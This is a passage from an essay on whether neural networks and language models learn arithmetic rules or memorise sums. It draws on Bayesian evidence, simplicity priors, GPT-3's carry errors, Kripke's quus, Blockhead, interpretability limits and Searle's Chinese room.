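The way a model reads numbers could also change how it adds. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time, because the methods people use for arithmetic depend on separating digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark make a similar point about Gemma 2 9B, which has a token for each digit and would somehow have to combine the digits before it could use a helix to represent the whole number.

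Sceptics still make much the same argument from models' outputs. *Exactness at Inference* cites tests on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, in which models that produced the right grid often failed the intermediate steps that should have led to it. The paper concludes that a right answer is not evidence that the model applied a rule. That goes too far, because a right answer on a new problem is at least some evidence against memorisation. The model may also use different steps from the ones a researcher expects. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, would fail a test that looked for a carried 1 inside it, but it would still get 36 + 59 right by a method that works for many other sums.

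## How far should success on unseen inputs raise our credence?

A right answer to a new problem is evidence against memorisation, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how strong that evidence is. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare our credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in two hypotheses. Let R be the hypothesis that a network has learned the rule, M a rival hypothesis and E the result of a test. Then

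P(R|E) / P(M|E) = [P(R) / P(M)] × [P(E|R) / P(E|M)]

P(R) is our credence in R before the test, and P(R|E) is our credence after it. P(E|R) is the probability of the test result if R is true. The first bracket on the right is the *prior odds*. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable the result is if R is true than if M is true. If the ratio is 1, the result should not change our odds.

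### Ten sums modulo 113

Suppose the network that adds modulo 113, trained on 30% of the table, gets ten randomly chosen held-out sums right. If it has learned the rule, it was certain to do so. If it has memorised its training sums and guesses elsewhere, it had a 1 in 113 chance on each sum, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the rule is 113¹⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁰. Someone who started out a million times more confident in memorisation than in the rule should end up about 3 × 10¹⁴ times more confident in the rule than in memorisation.

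A memoriser that ignores the order of the two numbers does much better, because it can answer 38 + 47 whenever 47 + 38 was in training. It can answer about 30% of held-out sums this way and guesses the rest, so its overall score is 0.30 + 0.70/113, or about 31%. Ten successes now favour the rule by only about 140,000 to 1, and the same sceptic's credence in the rule should be about 12%. Ten more successes would raise that to over 99.99%.

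| Rival to the rule | Share of held-out sums it gets right | Likelihood ratio after 10 successes | After 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises and guesses | 0.9% | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Memorises and ignores order | 31% | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Shortcut that works on 90% of sums | 90% | 2.9 | 38,000 |
| Shortcut that works on 99% of sums | 99% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Shortcut that works on every tested sum | 100% | 1 | 1 |

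A few correct answers on unseen sums are enough to refute pure memorisation, but correct answers, however many, count against a shortcut only if some of the tested sums are ones where the shortcut and the rule give different answers.

Test questions are therefore more useful when the rival explanations predict different answers. For example, one shortcut for ordinary addition uses only the two columns to the right to determine whether to carry. It gets about 97% of random nine-digit sums completely right, so a hundred successes on random sums favour the rule over the shortcut by only about 25 to 1. A single success on 444,444,445 + 555,555,555 would refute the shortcut, which always gets that sum wrong.

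Shintani designed the tests of a small transformer on this principle. The first sums changed only the layout. Next were three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, such as 241+320, and then sums with that carry, such as 289+173. A network that has trouble only with the layout should fail from the start, while one that has trouble only with the carry should do well until the carry appears.

Real networks also make mistakes. A network that applied the rule perfectly would make none, so we have to allow for slips, say on 1% of questions. A network that had only memorised its training examples would have to guess on held-out sums. If a network gets 90 out of 100 of them right, the result favours the rule over guessing by more than 10¹⁶⁰ to 1. But the same result favours a shortcut that works on 90% of sums over the rule by nearly two million to 1.

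### Why the real numbers are smaller

These calculations multiply the ratios for separate questions. This is valid only if the results are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that the result on one question doesn't affect the probability of success on the next. If a test includes both 47 + 38 and 38 + 47, the second success adds very little evidence.

We can sometimes fairly assume that a network's errors on different inputs are independent. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained networks many thousands of times to sort pictures of handwritten digits into odd and even. They could estimate the chance that a network would get several particular pictures wrong by multiplying the chances of it getting each one wrong. But in arithmetic, errors tend to come in groups because one missing skill affects many questions, as it did in Charton and Narayanan's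 Collatz models.

Test results are also dependent when we don't know how accurate the rival shortcut is. Suppose we know only that it works on some share q of the inputs, and that every value of q from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The probability that it passes n random tests is then the average of qⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). Ten successes favour the rule by 11 to 1 and a hundred by 101 to 1. The ratio grows so slowly because each success is also evidence that the shortcut, if the network is using one, works on a large share of inputs.

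Leaked test data can limit the likelihood ratio. If there is a 1% chance that all the test questions were in the training data, a pure memoriser has at least a 1% chance of passing, so the ratio can't exceed 100, however many questions we ask. Nanda and colleagues split the addition table into training and test sets themselves, so only a mistake in their program could have caused a leak. The risk is much greater with a language model trained on text from the internet.

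Bayes' theorem also can't compare the rule with hypotheses that nobody has listed. Suppose we give 45% credence to the rule, 45% to memorisation and 10% to something we haven't thought of. If this unknown method would also pass the test, success can raise our credence in the rule to at most 45/55, or 82%. Few people would have thought of the method Xu and colleagues' network used, which ignored the thousands digit, before seeing its answers to four-digit sums.

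A related mistake is to consider only one way a model could do well. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, added numbers of various lengths. The researchers chose arithmetic because they expected a model that did it well to have learned general rules, but they report that Gemma had not.

### A prior that favours simple functions

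When two hypotheses predict the same test results, we can prefer one only on the basis of prior odds or other evidence, such as the network's weights. We couldn't learn anything without some preference. There are 113⁸⁹³⁸ ways to fill in the part of the addition table that the network didn't train on. If we considered them all equally probable, we could learn nothing about the unseen sums from the training sums, and we would still have a 1 in 113 chance of guessing each answer.

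The usual remedy is to give simpler hypotheses more credence. We can measure simplicity by *description length*, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis down. Choosing one of 113 answers takes about 6.8 bits, so the complete table takes about 87,000 bits and the training sums alone take about 26,000. The rule, (a+b)%113, takes nine characters in a common programming language, or 72 bits at 8 bits per character.

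A standard way to turn lengths into credences is to halve the credence for each extra bit. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) calls this the Solomonoff prior and writes it as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest description of the hypothesis. With this prior, the rule starts out about 2²⁶⁰⁰⁰ times more probable than a table of the training sums. Ten successes on held-out sums multiply that ratio by only about 2⁶⁸, so the test would hardly change our credence.

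That can't describe neural networks, since the network that adds modulo 113 memorises its training sums first. It fails because a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The programming language has a symbol for addition and already treats 0 to 112 as numbers, but the network starts with arbitrary labels. Before training, its labels for the answers are interchangeable, so random weights are no more likely to produce the addition table than any other table made by shuffling those labels. There are 113! (113 × 112 × … × 1) such tables, or about 2⁶¹², so the chance that random weights produce the right one is at most 2⁻⁶¹². In the network's language, the rule therefore takes at least 612 bits to describe.

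The simpler the rule is for a learner, the less data it needs. Each training sum supplies at most 6.8 bits of information. An ideal learner that started with the programming language would need about 11 sums to pick out the rule, which takes 72 bits in that language. One that started with arbitrary labels would need 612 bits, and so at least 90 sums. Varma and colleagues' networks were near the threshold for generalising at 1,500 to 2,050 sums. Either the rule is far more complex for a network than 612 bits, or training falls far short of ideal Bayesian learning.

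Researchers who use code length as a prior for neural networks have had the same problem. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) presents a Bayesian model that predicts when a transformer will behave like a memorising predictor rather than a generalising one. In three sets of conditions, the transformer memorised more than the Bayesian model predicted, apparently because copying takes little code but is hard for a transformer to learn. The researchers got good predictions only after they multiplied the length of the generalising program by five.

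A simplicity prior is a good reason to prefer the rule to a memorised table. But it can also favour a shortcut over the rule, since a network that ignores the thousands column has less to learn than one that adds it.

### Is training a kind of Bayesian sampling?

Real networks might favour simple functions because more settings of their weights compute simple functions than complicated ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) states this claim in its title. Imagine setting a network's weights at random, over and over, and keeping only the settings that get every training example right. Among these, the share that compute a function f is

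P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

Here S is the training data, P(f) is the chance that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the chance that they fit the data. Functions that don't fit the data get zero probability, and the rest keep the odds relative to one another that they had before training.

Mingard and colleagues asked whether gradient descent finds functions with roughly these probabilities. In their main experiment, networks with two hidden layers trained on 10,000 pictures of digits and then labelled 100 new pictures as odd or even. The researchers treated each of the about 10³⁰ possible sets of labels as a different function. They trained the networks up to a million times and used a statistical approximation to estimate how often random sampling would produce each function. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The average error was 1.88%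 for gradient descent and 1.61% for sampling.

They concluded that networks generalise more because of their design than because of anything special about gradient descent, though they also found smaller differences that depended on the details of training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strong claim, that training simply samples from the Bayesian posterior, "likely false" for real networks. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko object that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks, that don't directly apply to practical networks.

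The size of the training set also matters. Earlier researchers had found that randomly sampled networks generalised worse than trained ones, but they had used at most 32 training examples. Pakman and colleagues estimated how well random networks, with each weight either 1 or −1, would generalise if they fitted 30, 300 or 600 pictures. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the number of pictures grew.

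Grokking is hard to explain on the sampling view. In most of their experiments, Mingard and colleagues stopped training as soon as a network got all its training examples right, and a network that groks modular addition is still memorising at that point. A commenter on an online forum argued that if the rule is simpler for the network than memorisation, random sampling should usually find the rule first. If it isn't simpler, sampling should rarely find it, and a network that did find it should soon go back to memorising. Grokking fits neither case, because the network memorises first, then learns the rule and keeps it. The commenter suggested a possible explanation, that a small network may take a long time to reach the larger region of weights where the rule is.

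Recent experiments give this answer some support. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, trained a one-layer transformer on x² + y modulo 67. Earlier work with the same set-up had estimated that weight settings that generalise greatly outnumber those that memorise. But Chan and colleagues found that the weights almost stopped moving once the network had memorised its training data. The distance they moved in 20 passes through the data fell about a hundredfold in the first 100 passes and kept falling. The network generalised much sooner when the researchers repeatedly swapped about 1% of the weights within each layer at random, and adding large random noise had a similar effect. If ordinary training had been sampling freely from the weight settings that fit the data, these disturbances should have made little difference.

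*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with the earlier estimate. As a network grokked arithmetic modulo 97, it moved steadily from a large region of weights that fit the training data to a small one. The researchers measured the region around one solution at a time, by how far they could move the weights in random directions before the network stopped fitting that data. They point out that many small regions can add up to more than a few large ones, so their result and the earlier estimate can both be true.

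The best-supported part of the sampling view is that random weights favour simple functions. Grokking is good evidence that training can take a very long time to find a simple function, so our prior for a particular network should depend on how long it has trained and on how much data. After 1,000 passes, we should expect the network that adds modulo 113 to be memorising, even if it would eventually learn the rule. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that measures of a network's complexity fall when it groks, but rightly adds that this isn't a proof about how gradient descent works.

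### GPT-3 and the missed carries

OpenAI applied several of these arguments to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, when it introduced the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). When given worked examples first, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit sums right, 80.2% of three-digit sums, around 25% of four-digit sums and fewer than 10% of five-digit sums. The researchers argued that it was calculating the answers rather than recalling them.

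No model could store a table of all the sums of two nine-digit numbers, since there are about 10¹⁸ of them, but table size doesn't rule out recall for three-digit sums. There are about a million of those, and each answer takes 11 bits, so GPT-3 could store them all more than 10,000 times over even if each of its weights held only one bit.

For short numbers, the better argument against memorisation is that the model never saw most of the possible sums. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that a small transformer learned to add numbers of up to three digits perfectly from about 2,500 examples, provided it wrote the last digit of the answer first. Those examples were 0.25% of the million possible sums, so even a memoriser that treated a + b and b + a as the same sum would have got only about 0.5% right.

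The researchers who trained GPT-3 didn't choose which sums it saw, so they searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17. A model that knew only those answers would have scored about 1%. The search would have missed sums in other forms, such as one forum commenter's example of a diet plan that lists 200 calories from one food, 150 from another and 350 in total. But for recall to explain GPT-3's score, the missed sums would have to outnumber the 17 by more than 90 to 1. Pure memorisation therefore looks very unlikely, though the search doesn't rule it out.

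The second piece of evidence was that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1. The researchers took this as a sign that it was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table". This is a strong argument against the idea that GPT-3 had memorised a table of whole sums, because a model that guessed when a sum was missing from its table would rarely give the answer that results from a missed carry.

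Another forum commenter replied that a model would make the same mistake if it had memorised the pattern for single digits and repeated it across the number. This seems right. Missed carries are at least as likely from a shortcut that adds each column without carrying as from an imperfect version of the school method, so the errors don't favour the school method.

GPT-3's right answers are evidence against the simplest shortcut, which is to add each column and never carry. That shortcut would get about 55% of two-digit sums right, but GPT-3 got 100%. On three-digit sums it would score about 30%, because only 0.55 × 0.55 of them need no carry into the tens or hundreds. To score 80.2%, GPT-3 must have correctly answered at least 70% of the sums that do need such a carry. It must therefore have used a better method, though not necessarily the one taught in school. It would also have been useful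 to check, as the forum asked, whether GPT-3 ever carried when it shouldn't. Such mistakes could come from a model that carries unreliably but not from one that never carries.

Even calling an error a "missed carry" may go too far, since GPT-J's most common error looked like a missed carry but probably wasn't one. The researchers who tested GPT-3 didn't report whether its errors were more common in sums that needed a carry.

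A model may also calculate some sums and recall others. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly gave 99,999,999 for 12,345,678 + 87,654,321. It gave the same answer when the researchers removed the last digit of the second number, although the right answer was then 21,111,110. The first success looks like recall of a familiar pattern, though this is only one example. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on 1,920 additions and tested it on some questions from the training set and some new ones. It got 68% right overall and did no better on the questions it had already seen, although we would expect it to do better on those if it had memorised them.

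### From small networks to language models

Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, uses evidence like this to dispute the claim that large language models are "just" lookup tables or pattern matchers. One of his examples is Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model with extra training on technical text, which solved about half of a set of difficult mathematics problems. Its developers searched the training data for the 100 problems on which it did best and found no trace of them. When they changed the wording and numbers of some problems, Minerva did no worse. Its written solutions also didn't resemble the published ones, except where the answers were very short.

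Changing the problems is the most informative of these checks, because it doesn't depend on a complete search of the training data. A model that had memorised the originals should have done worse on the altered versions. But a shortcut that works for a whole type of problem would still work if the numbers changed, so the check can't distinguish it from the rule. Grunewald acknowledges that Minerva's developers didn't look inside the model for its algorithms.

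His other main example is the network that adds modulo 113. Finding a rule in one transformer raises the prior odds that a language model has learned one too. How far it raises them depends on how similar the two cases are. Grunewald notes that addition is only a tiny part of a language model's training data, and that general rules compete with memorised information for space in its weights.

He also finds it hard to explain *phase changes* by rote memorisation alone. In a phase change, a model suddenly becomes able to do a task as it gets larger or trains for longer. This is his weakest evidence, and he himself offers another explanation, that some tasks don't allow partial success. Varma and colleagues later produced a sudden jump in accuracy in a simulation that contained only lookup tables.

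## Can any finite test tell the right rule from a rival?

However many sums a network gets right, some rule other than addition gives the same answers to all of them. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), though he was writing about people. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that, given what you have always meant by "plus", you should have answered 5. According to the sceptic, you have always meant *quus*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* defines like this:

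x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Kripke's rule "quus" gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If you have never added a number as large as 57, your past answers can't show whether you meant plus or quus. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, because everyone has a largest number they have added, and a rival rule can differ from plus above it.

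The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and that your memory and arithmetic are perfect, but suggests that in the past you meant a different rule by "plus". Kripke agrees that this suggestion is crazy. But if it's false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

The argument makes two claims. The first, that any finite record of behaviour fits many rules, is true, as Yuanshan Li shows in a 2025 essay, *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*. A child who continues 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111 may be listing the solutions of (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7)(x − 111) = 0.

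The other claim, which is much more controversial, is that nothing else about you determines which rule you were following either, so there is no fact about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists the facts that Kripke considered and rejected, including your tendency to give certain answers, the simplicity of addition and any special feeling of meaning it. Kripke thought it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything. To avoid this, he proposed that we can say someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with the community's in enough cases.

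Nelson Goodman had raised a similar problem about prediction in 1955. An object is *grue* if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but the two predict different colours later. Goodman asked what past cases give us reason to expect, while Kripke asked what a person meant. In both problems, the cases that would separate the rivals lie outside the sample. Rejecting grue and quus as needlessly complicated relies on a prior that favours simplicity, and simplicity depends on the language we use to measure it.

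Neural networks do learn rules like quus. The network that ignored the thousands digit learned one, and so did He and Wu's machine when it trained only on short binary sums. Its mistakes on longer sums were more common in the higher digits.

### When testing can finish

The network that adds modulo 113 receives only two numbers and an equals sign, so it has just 12,769 possible inputs. Because it always gives the same answer to the same input, testing each sum once determines which function it computes, even if that function differs from addition modulo 113 in only one sum.

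A language model's answer to a sum can depend on the text around it. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, imagine a model that answers 4 to 2 + 2 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it answers 5. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Even a sum as simple as 2 + 2 therefore gives a vast number of cases to test.

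A finite test can be enough to identify ordinary addition if we know enough about the machine, even though addition has infinitely many cases. Suppose a machine adds binary numbers column by column, starting from the right, and can pass only one of ten internal states from each column to the next. Correct addition needs two states, carry and no carry. A rival rule that carries correctly for 100 columns and then stops carrying needs at least 100 states to count the columns, so this machine can't be following it.

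By a standard theorem about such machines, any ten-state machine that differs from the two-state one must do so within the first 11 columns for some pair of numbers. There are 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, pairs of 11-digit binary numbers, including those with leading zeros. A computer could test them all and so rule out every such rival.

He and Wu reply to Kripke along these lines. They call a quantity a *coordinate* if it keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, as a position in the text does, and a *coincidence* if it records only whether two things match. They prove that any learner that relies on a coordinate while it answers has a possible twin, analogous to Kripke's quus, that behaves identically on all inputs up to the training length but differently on some longer input.

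For a learner that relies only on coincidences and a fixed set of symbols, states and records, He and Wu prove that a finite test is enough. If the learner is right on every input up to a certain length, it is right on every input its memory can hold. This is because its method is a finite table of what to do in each situation, and inputs up to that length use every entry that matters.

Short inputs can be enough to cover every situation the correct procedure will ever meet. Inputs of up to length 2 are enough for reversing a string, and inputs of up to length 9 for binary addition. Across six tasks, He and Wu trained 21 machines on inputs too short to cover every situation, and none of them generalised. But covering every situation doesn't guarantee success, because a machine with more states than it needs can fit the inputs with a different procedure, which is how training on binary sums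 of up to ten symbols could still produce a quus.

This is a good answer to the claim about evidence, but only for machines whose design we know. A network with 100 units, each stored as a 16-bit number, could have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states. The theorem about columns would then require a test that nobody could finish.

Another approach is to make an assumption about the function instead of the machine. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) begins with quus and looks for symmetries that fix how a function on lists extends to longer lists. Reversal has such a symmetry, because removing every 3 from a list and then reversing it gives the same result as reversing it and then removing every 3. A rival that reverses lists of up to 20 items and leaves longer ones unchanged lacks this symmetry. On a 21-item list containing one 3, removing the 3 first leaves 20 items, which the rival reverses, while removing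 it afterwards leaves those items in their original order. Assuming the symmetry therefore excludes this rival, but a test on short lists can't show that a network has the symmetry at every length.

### A machine that only looks things up

Behaviour that fits a rule may have another cause. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a visitor who keeps quiet in a cemetery, perhaps out of reverence or because of a sore throat. So even testing a network on every sum modulo 113 shows only which function it computes, not how it computes it.

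In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a giant table. The table contains every sensible conversation up to some length, with all the replies written in advance by people. The machine would pass any test of conversation within that length. Block argued that it still wouldn't be intelligent, because all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who wrote them. *Language Models and the Illusion of Understanding* compares the sceptical view of language models to this machine, which philosophers call Blockhead, and examines whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that view.

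An arithmetic version of Block's machine is easy to build. A complete table of sums modulo 113 would give the same answers as a network that adds by rotation. By the definition used here, the table hasn't learned the rule, though no test of its answers could show this.

Block's argument shows that such a machine is possible in principle, but two practical considerations limit how far the argument applies to trained networks. The first is the size of the table. A table of all sums of two 26-digit numbers would need more entries than the Earth has atoms, so a machine that could add any such pair would have to do some calculating, even if it only combined entries from small tables.

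The two cases also differ in where the entries come from. People filled in Block's table, but the network that adds modulo 113 trained on only 30% of the sums. If it did hold a complete lookup table, training must have produced the other 70% of the entries, so memorisation would not explain its right answers to unseen sums.

### Does looking inside help?

Suppose researchers understand every part of a machine that can affect its answers. To follow quus, the machine has to treat numbers of 57 or more differently from smaller ones, so some part of it must respond to how large a number is. If no part does, the researchers can predict its answer to 68 + 57 without having tested a number that large.

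He and Wu could make these predictions because they had designed their machines' memory. They predicted that a machine would behave as if its counters were unlimited until it had to look back a full cycle of them. Within this range, the machine gave the predicted output on all 2,562 test inputs. On another 8,521 inputs it retrieved a wrong record, but only after the input had gone beyond the range. On string reversal, measured accuracy beyond the range was on average within 0.27 percentage points of the prediction.

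Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the network. Nanda and colleagues removed the quantities that their proposed algorithm depends on, and the network then did worse than guessing. A lookup table that gave the same answers would not contain those quantities.

However, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that evidence of this kind may fit a huge number of explanations. They ask whether explanations are *identifiable*, a term they borrow from statistics to mean that only one explanation satisfies the tests. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network could build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check separately whether only the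 first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then found an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical steps, or about 45,500 interpretations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that might carry them out. They tested each candidate with transplants, as Grant and colleagues did with counts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different arrangements. When they started from circuits in larger networks, with five units per hidden layer, they found a median of 910,000 explanations.

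XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that the researchers added, so an explanation had very little behaviour to fit. When they trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A network that adds modulo 113 has far more behaviour to explain, but researchers still disagree about whether such networks use the clock or the pizza algorithm. Two different programs also fitted one of Grant and colleagues' counting networks equally well.

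All the explanations of the small network have it computing XOR and differ only in how it does so. This distinction between what a network computes and how it computes it also matters for plus and quus. If two explanations predict different answers to some sum, we can test the network on it, and if there is no such sum, we don't need to choose between them to know whether the network will add correctly. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar view, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network.

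A more serious danger is a part of the network that does nothing on the inputs tested. Suppose a network has a separate part that takes over when a number is 57 or more. Researchers who look for the circuit using only smaller numbers will find that removing this part changes nothing, so they will leave it out of their explanation. The explanation will then miss the same behaviour that the test missed. To avoid this, researchers have to show that the parts they left out can't affect the answer on other inputs either. Yip and colleagues made some progress towards this by putting a limit on the error of a whole layer, but work on language models is still far from it.

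In language models, it is often unclear what counts as the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP blocks, were much the same across tasks, so they revealed little about any one task. Circuits made of single units differed between tasks, but they also varied between examples of the same task.

### What is the machine meant to compute?

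Even complete knowledge of a machine might not answer Kripke's other claim. A natural reply to the sceptic is that you meant plus because you would have answered 125 if asked. Philosophers call this tendency to answer a *disposition*. The lecture notes *Kripkenstein* set out three objections Kripke makes to this reply. People are disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions don't match addition exactly. They can't take in numbers beyond a certain size, so their dispositions cover only some of the infinitely many sums that addition covers. And a disposition determines what you will answer, not what you ought to answer.

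Because some numbers are too large for you to add, the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Nothing you would do could then count against the claim that you meant quus. We might appeal to what you would answer if you had a much larger brain, but Kripke argues that nobody can say what that would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* adds that, on this argument, these extra dispositions don't exist, rather than merely being unknown.

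Kripke also rejects an appeal to machines, to which the same objections apply. Tanswell and Berg report that, when they wrote, Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 − 999,999,999,999,998. We call this a mistake because the calculator's designers meant it to subtract. Going by its behaviour alone, we could equally say that it perfectly computes a different function, one that agrees with subtraction on smaller numbers.

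Nobody writes a procedure into a neural network, so we can't appeal to its designer's intentions in quite the same way. When trained with enough weight decay, Doshi and colleagues' networks gave the true sums even where the training data had wrong answers. Those outputs were correct by the standard of addition, which the researchers had in mind, but wrong by the standard of the training data, and nothing in the weights determines which standard applies.

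He and Wu's machines illustrate the problem of limited memory. If a machine with small counters fails on long strings, we can describe it either as a reversing machine with too little memory or as a machine that correctly computes a different function, and both descriptions fit everything it will ever do.

There is good reason to choose the first, since larger counters were enough to correct the failures. The researchers could specify exactly what to enlarge and then enlarge it, whereas nobody knows what it would mean to enlarge a brain in the same way. Training had changed only one of the two parts, so the decision about which was the rule and which was memory doesn't seem arbitrary, though a sceptic can still object that the researchers had to make it.

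Kripke's second claim makes little difference to someone who only wants to know what a network will answer, because the weights and the input determine the scores it gives to possible answers, whether or not any fact settles what it means by them. The claim matters if we want to say that the network means addition by its plus sign, or that its wrong answers are mistakes in adding.

### How much assurance is enough?

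Li argues that we already live with the philosophical problem. School exams and tests of computer chips don't refute the sceptic, but they give us as much assurance as we need in practice. Li asks what would give us similar assurance about a language model.

Test scores alone seem a poor way to judge whether a network has learned a rule. Li cites a test in which o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, got four-digit multiplications right but only 69.2% of problems that multiplied a six-digit number by an eight-digit one. We would say that a nine-year-old who could multiply four-digit numbers had learned multiplication, without testing the child on longer ones.

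We trust the child partly because we can see the working. Li doubts that a model's written working deserves the same trust, since it is only more output from the model. Li thinks the best evidence would be an analysis of the model's internal mechanism, but thought such analysis worked only for toy networks. The traces of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku go somewhat beyond toy networks, but only for short sums. Without this kind of analysis, Li thinks it is premature to say that language models can't learn certain rules.

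Tanswell and Berg set a higher standard by asking whether mathematicians could rely on proofs written by language models. They argue that past success can never rule out a deviant concept, so it gives at best a high probability, which isn't the kind of justification mathematicians expect from a proof. They answer the objection that the same is true of human colleagues by arguing that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows deviant concepts to be rare among them and easy to correct, whereas language models already behave in strange and arbitrary ways.

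That reply weakens their case. They say their argument would still hold if models became arbitrarily reliable, but they treat models differently from people partly because models have behaved erratically so far. If models spent many years using concepts the way mathematicians do, we would have some of the same experience with them that we have with people. The comparison still wouldn't be exact, because we don't share a biology with models.

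Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to the testing of language models. They argue that success on held-out data, or on any finite set of unusual examples, doesn't show that a model has learned a rule. They also reject Kripke's solution as it stands, because other people continue to correct a speaker, while a model under test is checked only against a fixed list of past judgements.

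One proposal is to test abstraction and recursion separately. Abstraction means replacing particular numbers with variables. The test for it used 214 school maths problems, each paired with a new problem that has the same structure but a different story and different numbers. The model had to write down the general formula and then apply it to the new numbers. The recursion test checked whether a model could keep applying a procedure as the number of steps grew.

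These tests are more informative than a single score because they show whether a model fails to find the formula or fails to use it. But they are also finite, so Kripke's argument applies to them as much as to the tests they are meant to replace. The argument shows that the data fit many rules, not that training will produce a wrong one. It therefore doesn't support Barman and colleagues' further conclusion that we shouldn't expect models to learn rules from finite data. People also learn addition from a finite number of examples.

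Their other evidence is that models add almost perfectly up to the longest numbers in their training, but their accuracy collapses on longer numbers. They reason that a model with the rule should keep succeeding or get worse gradually as its memory or precision runs out. But they count an answer as right only if every digit is right, and by that measure the accuracy of a machine with the rule can collapse too. For example, on random strings of 70 binary digits, the reversing machine whose counters repeat after 60 steps should get about 93% of the digits right but only one complete string in 1,024.

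## Does learning the structure of numbers amount to semantics?

Even if a network has learned to add modulo 113, its token for 4 doesn't necessarily mean the number four, because a person can follow a rule for handling symbols without knowing what they stand for. Power and colleagues invited readers to try this by guessing the operation in one of their tables, which they printed with English, Hebrew and Greek letters in place of the numbers.

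### Symbols without meaning

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook in English that told him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the Chinese symbols that came in. If the rulebook were good enough, people outside would think someone in the room understood Chinese, though Searle wouldn't understand a word. He argued that a computer is in the same position, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

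The Chinese room argument also applies to arithmetic. We could give someone 113 unfamiliar characters, a list of coordinates for each one, and instructions for adding by rotation. They would do arithmetic with the coordinates without needing to learn that the characters themselves stand for numbers.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sets out how the argument applies to language models. Training rewards a model only for predicting symbols, which is a matter of *syntax*, the patterns in which symbols follow one another. To conclude that the trained model has only syntax, one must also assume that syntax is not enough for semantics. Søgaard treats this assumption as an empirical claim that could be false.

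Searle's argument is weak if it relies only on the training task. Nanda and colleagues trained their network only to give the right symbol, but it came to represent the numbers as points around circles. Searle could reply that the circles are just more syntax. The experiments can't settle whether he would be right, because that depends on what we count as semantics.

Bender and Koller make a similar argument about an intelligent octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually takes one person's place. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained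 only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

For numbers, the equivalent of the bear would be a request to count something. The network that adds modulo 113 can't determine whether there are three sticks on the beach, because it has no way to receive information about sticks. Most people would think that someone who couldn't do this with the sticks in front of them didn't fully know what "three" meant.

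### Meaning as a role

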